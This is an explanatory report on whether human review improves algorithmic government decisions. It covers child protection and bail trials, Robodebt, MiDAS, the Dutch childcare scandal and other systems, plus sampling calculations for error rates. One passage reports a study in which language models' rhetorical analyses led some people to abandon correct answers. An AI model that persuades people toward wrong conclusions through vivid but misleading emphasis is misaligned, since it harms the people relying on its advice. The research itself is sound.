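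Officials with the risk score didn't investigate the riskiest children more often, but some families with high scores already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills think the score improved decisions by saving the teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes support this a little, since teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Nearly all the improvement came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

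This evidence is good but not conclusive. The injury result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the combined index narrowly passes it (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six hospital measures before the trial but did not specify in advance how to combine them, and one reasonable alternative gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). The trial also found no clear fall in repeat reports or removals to foster care. Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied a similar tool in another agency but, according to Grimon and Mills, had too little data to detect effects on children.

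### How the score might have done alone

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined which children were investigated. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, regardless of the family's history, and rules one out for others. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They sorted the children whose teams had no access to the tool into four groups.

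| Workers' actual decision | Decision by score alone | Harm to the child under the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As observed |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | As observed |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | Assumed to be no worse than observed |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | As observed, minus an assumed benefit from the visit |

The assumption in the third row favours the score, because it means cancelling the workers' investigations does no damage. For the fourth row, the researchers tried benefits ranging from zero to very large.

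Even with this advantage, the score alone did slightly worse than workers with the score, unless a visit reduced harm by at least one standard deviation, about twice the gap in harm between children who went into foster care and those who didn't. But the difference in performance was "statistically indistinguishable" from zero. The abstract says more firmly that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but the trial supports that claim less well than the claim that the score helped the workers.

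This exercise also cannot show whether workers without the tool did better than the score alone, because its assumptions guarantee that the score comes out at least as well.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the teams should have relied on the score more. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Teams with the tool had already found most of the children whom a compulsory visit would have helped. Relying on the score alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families, without a larger reduction in harm for those groups.

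### Judges who override a risk score

Evidence from bail courts is much less favorable to human discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. A points system rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases.

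An override isn't necessarily a mistake, because a lenient judge may accept the score's ranking of defendants but want to release more of them. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared how many of those 80 got into trouble with how many would have if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores.

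Some of the defendants with the lowest scores were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released should be close to the rate for that whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

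By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, but this estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure, and the true share could plausibly be from about 40% to 97%. In the *Review of Economic Studies* version, Angelova and colleagues again report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

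The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might have worried more about violent crime than missed hearings. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A large majority also did worse in separate analyses by defendants' race, age, education and charge.

All these judges could see the score, so the study has no comparison group that decided without it. The study therefore doesn't show that the score made the judges' decisions worse or failed to improve them. The judges might have done even worse without the score, as the officers in the invented example did.

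### What the better judges did

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, at similar scores and for similar defendants. Their years of experience, politics and legal training didn't distinguish them either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background characteristic was clearly related to performance.

Better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. The written report on each defendant included details such as homelessness, signs of mental illness and an officer's warnings about danger to others. Weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the warnings. In a survey, weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while better judges attached more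 to mental health, drug use and money.

Weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants. A benefits officer who has just handled a flagrant fraud might similarly be too harsh with the next claimant.

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the better judges weren't just lucky. *Man and machine* still treats the explanation as suggestive, because 62 judges is a small sample for working out why a few succeed.

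### Why the studies disagree

The studies look less contradictory once their comparisons are side by side.

| Study | Who decided | With advice, compared with person alone | With advice, compared with machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Experiment participants | Better | Worse |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A judge | No clear difference | Probably better (estimated) |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five | Better | Slightly better, but not clearly (estimated) |
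| Angelova and colleagues | 62 judges, each alone | Not measured | Worse for 90% of judges (estimated) |

Advice helped people in two of the three studies that tested this, and did no clear harm in the third. The results differ mainly on whether the person improves on the machine, as the last column shows.

The two bail studies disagree partly because they compared judges with algorithms in different ways. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the county's recommendations unchanged, including their stricter threshold. The Dane County trial also evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. If judges there vary as much as those in the mid-Atlantic city, that judge could easily be unusually good.

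The social workers' extra information probably explains more. They had the new allegation and knew that the tool did not. The county had deliberately kept the tool narrow, and its training for social workers included examples where the score should not decide the case. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI work best together under these conditions, when the person knows more than the AI about part of the task and knows which part.

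Most of the bail judges made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, and usually asked the defendant no questions. They had a little information beyond the score, and most of them used it badly. The bail score also predicted exactly what the judges had to predict, whereas the child protection score predicted foster care and the team had to decide where a visit would help. This left the team more room to contribute than the judges had.

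A benefits officer who reads only the software's summary is in a worse position than the bail judges, while one who calls the claimant is more like the social workers.

The bail hearings were also shorter, generally less than five minutes, while about a quarter of the child protection discussions lasted at least 15. Most of the reduction in harm occurred in cases with those longer discussions. But teams spent longer on harder cases, and the trial didn't vary how long they had, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

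There is less evidence on groups. Teams made every child protection decision, so Grimon and Mills could not compare them with individuals. Larger teams did not clearly reduce harm more than smaller ones, and the county didn't choose team sizes at random. In the flight simulator experiments, pairs made as many errors as individuals, though they had less reason than a child protection team to divide up the work. Teams also take a lot of staff time. If five officials in the invented agency discussed a draft for ten minutes, they would use 50 minutes of staff time, while one official can decide the claim without any software in 30 minutes.

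### Overriding the right cases

An official can also choose which advice to follow for bad reasons, such as ethnic stereotypes. Three survey experiments in the Netherlands tested this by asking people to judge teachers. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias. But in the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

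The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the participants may have been unusually alert to discrimination. The result is an encouraging sign that officials can avoid selective adherence, but weaker evidence that they do so in an ordinary year. The experiments also compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person, so they don't rule out the simpler problem that people rely on advice whatever its source.

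A recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks, since a judge who followed one can presumably point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. The Colorado tool gave the teams a number but no recommendation, so they still needed their own reason for a decision.

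*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) bears on whether making officials answer publicly improves their use of algorithms. It examines judges facing competitive elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed.

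Public exposure made the judges agree with the algorithm more often but did not noticeably improve their decisions. Voters probably notice a released defendant who commits a crime more than a harmless one who stays in jail, so following a recommendation to detain is the safe choice for a judge. An official whose name is on benefit refusals might likewise learn to follow recommendations to refuse if managers investigated every wrong payment and ignored wrong refusals.

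### From risk scores to language models

The field trials used fairly simple scores, which combined facts about a person's history into a number. A language model can read the whole file and write an argument for refusing the claim. That could change both what the official adds to the decision and how easily the official is misled.

The social workers would have lost much of their advantage over the Colorado tool if it had read the new allegation. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could follow themes through a case, but they couldn't pick out the notes relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. The researchers concluded that models should assist caseworkers, not replace them. Newer models may well read the notes better, and the study didn't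 test whether caseworkers decided better with the models' help.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, make the Dane County bail decisions. It ordered needless bail more often than the judge did. But it received only the facts behind the risk score, and it is far weaker than current models, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

A different risk is that written arguments can persuade people to abandon correct answers. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read a language model's analysis, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. However, for every model except one, a non-trivial number of people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Some participants changed their minds after the analysis emphasised one striking detail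 or made a bad outcome seem more vivid. A draft refusal that dwells on a claimant's holiday photographs could mislead a benefits officer in the same way.

Some of that improvement might have come from thinking about the question twice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which recommends how to design such trials, distinguishes this before-and-after design from trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. It also considers whether a trial measures how the effect changes as people get used to the tool. In Colorado, the reduction in harm was similar for children who entered during the first three quarters of the trial. It disappeared for those who entered in the last quarter, perhaps because the researchers had less time to observe them. Seventeen months is long for a trial in this field, but a department may keep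 its software for ten years.

The Home Office's asylum pilot gave officials summaries from a language model, but it didn't assign cases at random, and the officials still made the decisions.

A benefits department could compare officers alone, officers with software, and software alone by using closed claims, where no claimant would be affected and the law on who decides wouldn't prevent it. Experienced officials would first establish the right answers for 1,000 old claims from the original evidence. Other officers would then decide half of the claims with the software's draft and half without, and the department would also mark the drafts on their own. At 30 minutes for an unaided decision and ten for a checked draft, the whole test would take about 830 hours, a little over half of one official's casework year. A test of this size could distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one. Finding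 out whether officers improve on the software means distinguishing 7% from 5%, which would take several times as many claims.

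## What has human review done in working government systems?

Agencies rarely run experiments like the ones in Colorado and Dane County. Most of what we know about review in practice comes from inquiries, audits and lawsuits. These tend to follow disasters, so they probably make review look worse than it usually is. But they cover hundreds of thousands of real decisions, and some of the agencies later counted their mistakes.

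### Robodebt: 20,000 investigations a year, then 20,000 letters a week

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear case of a government removing human checks to save money. The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office, and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Glenn (2017), who investigated the scheme as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that staff investigated only the 20,000 or so highest-risk discrepancies because the department couldn't afford to investigate the rest.

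In those investigations, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Robodebt dropped most of this. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the software took the earnings the employer had reported, often for a whole year, and averaged them over the fortnights. It then raised a debt for any fortnight when the average was too high for the benefit the person had received.

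Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then claims benefits for the other 13 and correctly declares no income. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$500 to each fortnight, so she appears to have failed to declare A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. An officer who phoned her or her employer would probably have found the error.

The department didn't want officers to make those calls. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme explained that the predicted savings depended on reducing, and preferably eliminating, human involvement (overview reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

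In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases its officers had previously investigated in a year. It planned 783,000 of these interventions for 2016–17. If a proper investigation took three hours, which is only a guess, investigating them all would have taken about 1,570 officials, each working 1,500 hours a year.

By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

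Officials had been more involved the year before. From July 2015, while the department was still building the online system, staff applied the same method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. If a person didn't respond, staff could still raise the debt from the tax data, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The officers could help the people they spoke to, but everyone else was subject to the same bad rule that the software later applied.

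People could also ask for a review after receiving a debt. Glenn describes Ms C, who had worked irregular hours for several employers while studying. The online system calculated that she owed A$4,386. She asked for a reassessment in early November 2016, and 11 weeks later, in January, staff worked through the figures and reduced the debt to A$508. In the meantime, a debt collector had demanded the full amount, and an officer had wrongly marked her case as complete, which produced a letter saying she owed nothing. She told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress. Her case shows that a person with the payslips could find an error of almost A$3,900, but Glenn chose it as an illustration, so it can't tell us how often reassessment reduced a debt.

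About 20% of people who responded to the letters turned out to owe nothing, and critics at the time called this the error rate. Glenn objected that the earlier manual investigations had cleared a similar share. His objection to the label is fair, because the letters were requests for an explanation. But the 20% also excludes everyone who never replied, and their debts were the most likely to be based on averaging.

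Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate on the information the department had when it made each decision, and recommended improvements to the letters and the service. That conclusion depended partly on what officials had told his office. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, misled officials preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people investigated. The Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

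The department restored the telephone number in early 2017 and sent more complex cases to staff, but it kept averaging income. The Australian Government's *Government Response* to the Royal Commission counts 220,439 reviews before the 2017 changes and 928,751 in the later phases, so about four-fifths of them came after the press reported the problem. The scheme stopped relying on averaging only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method did not comply with social security law. The government then cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to repay the money.

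The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. By June 2026 it had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### MiDAS: error rates with and without an investigator

Michigan, unlike Australia, published separate error rates for cases decided by a computer alone and cases that also went to a member of staff. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify people who had supposedly claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final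 results.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an earlier round of the review. Michigan Public's *Unemployment agency official reassigned after thousands wrongly accused of fraud* (2017) reported that the agency had by then looked at about 22,000 of the computer-only cases and upheld 1,462. The 85% figure is better because it covers all the computer-only cases.

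In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. They could still have to repay the money, but they avoided the heavy penalty that came with a finding of fraud.

The figures are consistent with almost any level of skill among the investigators, so they don't show that the investigators roughly halved the error rate. Suppose the software sent investigators the same mix of cases that it decided alone, so that 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong, and the investigators never cleared a real fraudster. For 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, the investigators must have cleared 73 of the 85 wrong accusations and missed 12. They would then have caught 86% of the wrong accusations, which is very good.

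Now suppose the software handled the weakest cases without investigators, and only 44 of every 100 accusations it sent to them were wrong. The investigators could then have signed every accusation they received without reading it and produced the same result. To tell these possibilities apart, we'd need to know how many people the investigators cleared, but the agency's review covered only people it had penalised.

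Either way, an official had been involved in about 9,900 findings that the agency later reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages for a three-month quarter over its weeks, so someone who worked in January and was unemployed in March appeared to have hidden wages in March. Robodebt made the same mistake by averaging income over fortnights.

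An investigator who accepted a quarterly average as proof could read the whole file carefully and still wrongly accuse someone. More time per case wouldn't have helped much unless the investigator used it to ask the employer for weekly figures. Even during the later review, employers were often slow to supply those figures. The agency reversed the finding if the employer didn't supply them, so some of the people whose findings were reversed may have hidden wages.

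In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. This is a little surprising, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes these cases as already having included contact with the claimant. That earlier contact, whatever form it took, often didn't bring out the facts that mattered.

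Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud decision. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. That figure isn't comparable with the 44%, because the appeals weren't only about fraud, people are more likely to appeal a bad decision, and hearings often bring out new evidence.

The state reassigned the agency's director to "special projects" in January 2017. The review led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. Some claimants also sued, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that they waited nearly nine years for a settlement of another $20 million.

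### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of parents were harmed even though officials checked the cases that software flagged. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent, and an official manually checked the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that this official received no information about why the score was high.

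An official in that position knows only that the computer flagged the application as suspicious and can't check whether the reason was good. In some cases it wasn't, because one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The score did less damage than what happened after the check. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole benefit for the year. In an invented example, a parent with receipts for all but €200 of their share might have to repay €10,000. An official who applied this rule accurately would do the family as much harm as a careless one. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the strict reading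 until October 2019, so parents who appealed before then usually had the same rule applied to them again.

Officials started some of the worst cases in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal themselves, so the scandal is limited evidence of how people review algorithms. In 2014 they suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of parents who used it, without properly examining each family's case. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017 for its treatment of 232 of these families. A government advisory committee later described the authority's approach to them as institutional bias.

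Deference to a model was only part of the trouble in the Netherlands. Many officials were also suspicious of the applicants it flagged, and the rule left them little room to be proportionate. A parliamentary inquiry called the result an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. There seems to be no published figure for how often officials cleared applications the model had flagged.

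### Clerks in Poland

Poland counted how often job centre clerks disagreed with the software that profiled unemployed people. From 2014, job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed the jobseeker and entered the answers into a computer, which calculated the profile. The clerk could change the result. About a third of people were given the profile with the least support.

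Clerks in Poland overrode the computer's profile of an unemployed person in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 study by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Researchers attributed the low rate to a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. More staff might fix the lack of time, but wouldn't reduce the fear of supervisors.

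A low rate of changes doesn't by itself prove that clerks were missing errors. The profiles might have been good, and there was no agreed right answer to check them against. The rate could also understate how much clerks intervened, because a clerk who thought the computer would put someone in the wrong profile could interpret a vague answer more generously when entering it, and that wouldn't count as a change.

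Still, one in 170 is very low for a short questionnaire about something as complicated as a person's chance of finding work. The clerk had also just met the person, and the evidence from child protection suggests that this should help. But knowing more than the software makes little difference if the clerk has to get into a dispute with a supervisor to use that knowledge.

Jobseekers couldn't do much about a wrong profile either, as there was no ordinary appeal against it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, mainly because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out what data the job centres collected. The government abolished profiling the following year. The ruling didn't depend on whether the clerks were really making the decisions, which was the issue in the Austrian courts.

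### A Home Office tool that makes rejection harder

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what enforcement action officials should take and which cases to deal with first. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests and publicised them in 2024. The Home Office says an official considers each recommendation and remains responsible for the decision.

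Rejecting a recommendation takes an official more effort than accepting it, because only a rejection requires a written explanation.

Suppose accepting a recommendation takes ten seconds and explaining a rejection takes three minutes (both times are invented). An official who accepts 100 recommendations needs about 17 minutes. One who rejects five of them needs about 31 minutes, not counting time spent thinking. A manager who compared the two by output would rate the more careful official as slower.

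The Home Office has a reasonable motive for asking officials why they reject a recommendation. Their written reasons help developers find the tool's errors, and it would be odd to keep no record of why an official overrode a recommendation about removing someone from the country. But the department learns nothing from accepted recommendations, which would include any errors that officials missed. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of those cases.

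Outsiders can't tell whether IPIC works well, because there seems to be no published figure for how often it makes errors or how often officials reject its recommendations. The people affected would also struggle to find out, because they may not know the tool was used in their case.

### The screeners who noticed a fault

The best evidence that officials can catch a machine's errors in ordinary work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff who screen calls to the county's child protection hotline have seen a machine-generated risk score from 1 to 20 for each report when deciding whether to send an investigator. For the highest-risk reports, investigation was the default unless a supervisor approved an exception.

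For a time, a fault caused the software to miscalculate some inputs, so the score screeners saw was sometimes too high or too low. This unintentionally created something close to an experiment, which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

Researchers recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the one the screener saw. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even for the high scores that needed a supervisor's approval to override. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated two reports showing 18 equally often, even if the correct score for one of them was 9.

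The screeners' decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores after the county introduced it, so they were using the tool but discounting some of its scores. They had heard the allegation from the caller and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If a score was high because the software had processed that history incorrectly, the screener could see that the records didn't support it.

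De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't establish that the children were safer as a result, and the screeners didn't catch every wrong score. The fault was also easier to catch because it lay in the inputs, which the screeners could see by other means. Michigan's quarterly averaging was a fault in the method, and investigators who used the same method had no independent way to notice it.

A later study of the same county suggests that the screeners corrected more than this one fault. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children's cases. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the decisions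 were more accurate, but in interviews the workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they thought the algorithm got wrong.

### Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used software for several years to select benefit claims for a person to check. Its longest-running machine learning model flags risky requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An agent then reviews the flagged requests. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* described the model in 2025 as the only machine learning model the department was using at scale.

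Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports figures that the department's top civil servant gave MPs. Over three years, agents rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million, or about £700 a request at most. His figures don't include the number of flagged requests that agents approved, so we can't calculate how often agents disagreed with the model.

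According to the ministerial answer, the model is about three times better than a control group at finding high-risk requests. This is a more useful comparison than most agencies offer, but "three times better" can still mean that most flags are wrong. If 5% of requests in the control group were fraudulent, 15% of the flagged ones would be. The people who made the other 85% would be entitled to the loan but would have to wait for it while they had little or no money.

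Human review can't fully correct bias in which claims a system flags. In *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, says that the system the Department for Work and Pensions used to detect fraud in advances discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. If a model wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as others and agents then clear everyone wrongly flagged, the final decisions are right, but disabled claimants still wait for their money twice as often. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department agreed to publish its analysis of bias, and in July 2025 it released a fairness assessment of the advances model.

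An older DWP scheme used an algorithm to pick Housing Benefit claims for councils to check. In 2024 the Guardian reported, using results obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that about two-thirds of the claims flagged as high risk over three years had turned out to be correct. More than 200,000 people had been checked unnecessarily. Council staff evidently didn't just ratify the flags, but clearing the false ones took a lot of public money and claimants' time.

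In November 2026 the department was running a limited live test of another model, which picks Universal Credit claims for review. In the advances scheme, a person may wait longer for an advance, but here someone already living on Universal Credit could lose the payment that covers their rent. A small test is a good time to record how long agents spend on each flagged claim, how many they clear, and what they find in a random group of unflagged claims. This information is much harder to reconstruct afterwards, as Michigan found when it had to reopen more than 60,000 cases.

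Australia has gone further in limiting what its reviewers can do. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a program now calculates support packages for older people who need care. A human assessor meets the person and enters the information, but cannot override the result. Like the Polish clerk, the assessor has first-hand knowledge of the case, but the clerk was allowed to disagree. A fixed calculation treats people with the same answers alike, but if the program weighs some condition badly, the only official who has seen the condition's effects can only report the problem and hope someone else acts on it.

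### What reviewers could change, and what agencies published

| System | Who reviewed | What they had to go on | How often they changed the result | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, online phase | Nobody, unless the person got in touch | Nothing | No reviewer | Averaging did not comply with the law |
| MiDAS, referred cases | Investigators | The case and some contact with the claimant | Not known | 44% of fraud findings reversed |
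| Dutch childcare benefit | Tax officials | A high score with no reasons | Not known | Tens of thousands of parents harmed |
| Polish profiling | Job centre clerks | An interview | 0.58% | Accuracy never established |
| Home Office IPIC | Immigration officials | A recommendation | Not known | Not known |
| Allegheny hotline | Call screeners | The call and the family's records | More often when the score was wrong | Screeners partly made up for a fault |
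| Universal Credit advances | Benefits agents | A flagged request | Not known | About 7,000 requests rejected |

Reviewers did best in Allegheny, where they had information that didn't come from the software and a realistic chance of acting on it. The Polish clerks had such information but seldom acted on it. The Dutch officials could investigate a case but didn't know why the model had flagged it.

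In the worst cases, better reviewers would have made only a limited difference, because the problem was policy. Income averaging was the main fault in Robodebt and the most common reason for reversing MiDAS findings that staff had handled. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing rule caused much of the harm. A reviewer could have spotted that these policies were producing absurd results, but only someone more senior could have changed them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to tell managers when a programme is going wrong. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

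The table has only one override rate, from a scheme that ended in 2019. It has no column for review time because there seem to be no published figures for any of the seven systems. MiDAS has the only proper error rates, which Michigan produced after a scandal and under pressure from a member of Congress. The Home Office did better in its asylum pilot, reporting both time savings and how many AI summaries were faulty, but the pilot covered only a few hundred cases.

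A benefits department has good reason not to publish the exact signs of fraud that its model looks for, since fraudsters would avoid them. That reason doesn't apply to the number of flagged claims that officials cleared or the average time they took.

Most of these figures would also be easy to collect. Software that records an official's approval can easily record when they opened the file and whether they changed the result, which gives review times and override rates. Review times would be rough, because a file can be open while nobody is reading it. Measuring error rates takes more work, because experienced officials have to decide some cases again, but in the invented agency 1,000 cases would take only a third of one official's year.

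## Can an agency review only some cases and still correct its errors?

An agency can learn how often its software is wrong by checking a few thousand cases, but it can correct a particular wrong decision only if somebody looks at that case. Governments that promise human review rarely specify whether they want it to measure the error rate or to correct individual decisions. The costs are very different, as shown by the invented agency, which decides 1 million claims a year with software that gets 5% of them wrong.

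### What a random sample can measure

Suppose the agency wants to estimate its error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. (If it repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of its estimates would be that close.) The number of randomly chosen claims it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here *p* is the error rate, *m* is the margin, and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. With an error rate of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, the agency needs to check about 1,825 claims. At ten minutes each, that takes about 304 hours, compared with about 167,000 hours for all one million.

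The formula doesn't include the total number of claims. An agency with 100 million claims would also need to review about 1,825, and one with 10,000 would need slightly fewer, about 1,540. The cost of measuring the error rate therefore barely rises with volume, unlike the cost of reviewing every case.

Ten minutes may not be enough, though. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers who spend ten minutes on a draft catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct drafts. If the agency counted their changes, it would estimate an error rate of 4.9%. That is close to the true rate of 5% only because the errors they missed and the correct drafts they changed almost cancel out. If better software reduced the true rate to 0.5%, the same reviewers would report about 2.3%.

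Officials therefore need to decide the sampled claims afresh, without seeing the draft. At 30 minutes per claim, this takes about 913 hours, or three-fifths of the time one official spends on casework in a year. That is still a small amount of staff time for an agency of this size.

Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point requires four times as many claims, about 7,300. Software that makes few errors is also harder to measure, because a margin of one percentage point is useless when the error rate is 0.5%. Estimating that rate to within 0.1 percentage points requires about 19,000 claims.

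The average can also hide a group of claimants for whom the software works badly. Measuring each of 20 groups as precisely as the whole would mean reviewing 36,500 claims, assuming similar error rates. At 30 minutes each, that is full-time work for 12 officials. If one claimant in 500 has a particular condition, a random sample of 1,825 claims will include about four people with it, so the agency has to select their files deliberately.

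The agency needs less precision to detect a very high error rate. In 100 claims from one group, an error rate of 5% would produce about five errors and a rate of 30% about 30. The agency could therefore screen all 20 groups for problems that serious by reviewing 2,000 claims.

Sampling also has to continue after launch. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, explain that a model's performance can decline without any obvious failure when the data it receives change. If the agency samples 1,825 claims a year, or five a day, it would probably need a month or two to notice that its error rate had doubled from 5% to 10%.

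The sample would contain about 91 wrong decisions. Even if officials corrected all of them, more than 49,900 of the 50,000 wrong decisions would still stand.

Some of those claimants could benefit indirectly. If 20 of the 91 errors came from software misreading the same form, about 11,000 of the year's errors probably did too. The agency could fix the software, search for every claim that included the form and decide those claims again. It can't do this for errors with no common cause, such as a draft that didn't reflect one sentence in a doctor's letter.

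### Twenty years of sampled review for American veterans

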